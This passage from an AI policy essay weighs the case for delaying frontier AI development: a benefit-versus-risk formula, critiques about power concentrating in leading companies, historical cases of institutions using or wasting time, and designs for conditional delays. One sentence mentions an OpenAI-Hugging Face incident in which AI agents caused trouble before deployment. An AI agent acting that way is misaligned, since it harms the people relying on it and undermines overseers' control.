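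Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. To compare this harm with the risk of catastrophe, suppose AI's benefits would otherwise last T years and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A delay of D years is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about D/T. For a one-year delay and a century of benefits, this is one percentage point. The calculation treats all years as equally valuable, but a patient who dies during the delay gets nothing from later safety. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so people who accept the formula can still disagree about whether to delay.

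Many critics worry more about who would hold the power. An agreement between the leading companies could protect them from competitors as well as the public from AI. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

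This objection is strong against voluntary pledges but weaker against the proposed law. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined process, states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Restricting public access while development continues gives a few companies a growing advantage over everyone else, but slowing development does not widen that gap, though it may still protect the leading companies.

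Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, object to all extraordinary measures. They argue that keeping AI in the hands of a few approved developers creates single points of failure, because one flaw or bad decision can affect everybody. They also argue that it leaves society with little practice in coping if the restrictions fail.

Their argument is most convincing against a long pause that depends on permanent control of who may build AI. It is much weaker against embedded evaluators and public incident reports, which would serve their own policy goal of reducing uncertainty about the risks. Slow adoption also offers little protection against incidents like the OpenAI-Hugging Face one, where the agents caused trouble before any customer had adopted them.

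### Whether institutions would use the extra time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If they move that slowly, delaying AI progress by a few months may achieve nothing outside the AI companies. Amodei says clearly what his own researchers would do with more time, but for the rest of society he mentions only more time for public debate.

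Institutions have wasted time before. PHP's maintainers left two worrying bugs unfixed for two years, and some systems still use 1024-bit RSA keys long after the deadline for US agencies to stop using them. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI could also be wasted if the standards businesses are waiting for are still unfinished in December 2027.

People and organisations have also used time well. Cryptographers broke SIKE before it could become a standard, and Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. In both cases, those who had the time knew exactly what they had to do and had the skills and authority to do it.

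A delay can help if governments and companies decide beforehand what work it is for, who will do it and who will pay. For a model that is good at hacking, the work might be to patch a published list of critical programs. Someone outside the company then has to check how much of the patching is finished. Without that check, the delay can end before the work is done, because a date has arrived or a rival has released something new.

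If a delay ends only when certain work is finished, people have a reason to hurry, but opponents of AI also have a reason to stall. A fixed end date prevents this stalling but rewards anyone who just waits. A government could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum delay, publishing the tests that would end it, and requiring a public decision by a certain date if the tests are still not met.

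A delay has to be long enough for the slowest essential task. Six weeks can be enough for a company to secure its own systems, but at their recent rate open-source maintainers would patch only about 140 more flaws in that time, a small part of their backlog. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would still be more than a year from starting. Governments can start recruiting people to test models, training more software maintainers and listing old equipment now, because none of this depends on an agreement to slow AI. If they wait for an agreement, hiring could easily take up the whole delay.
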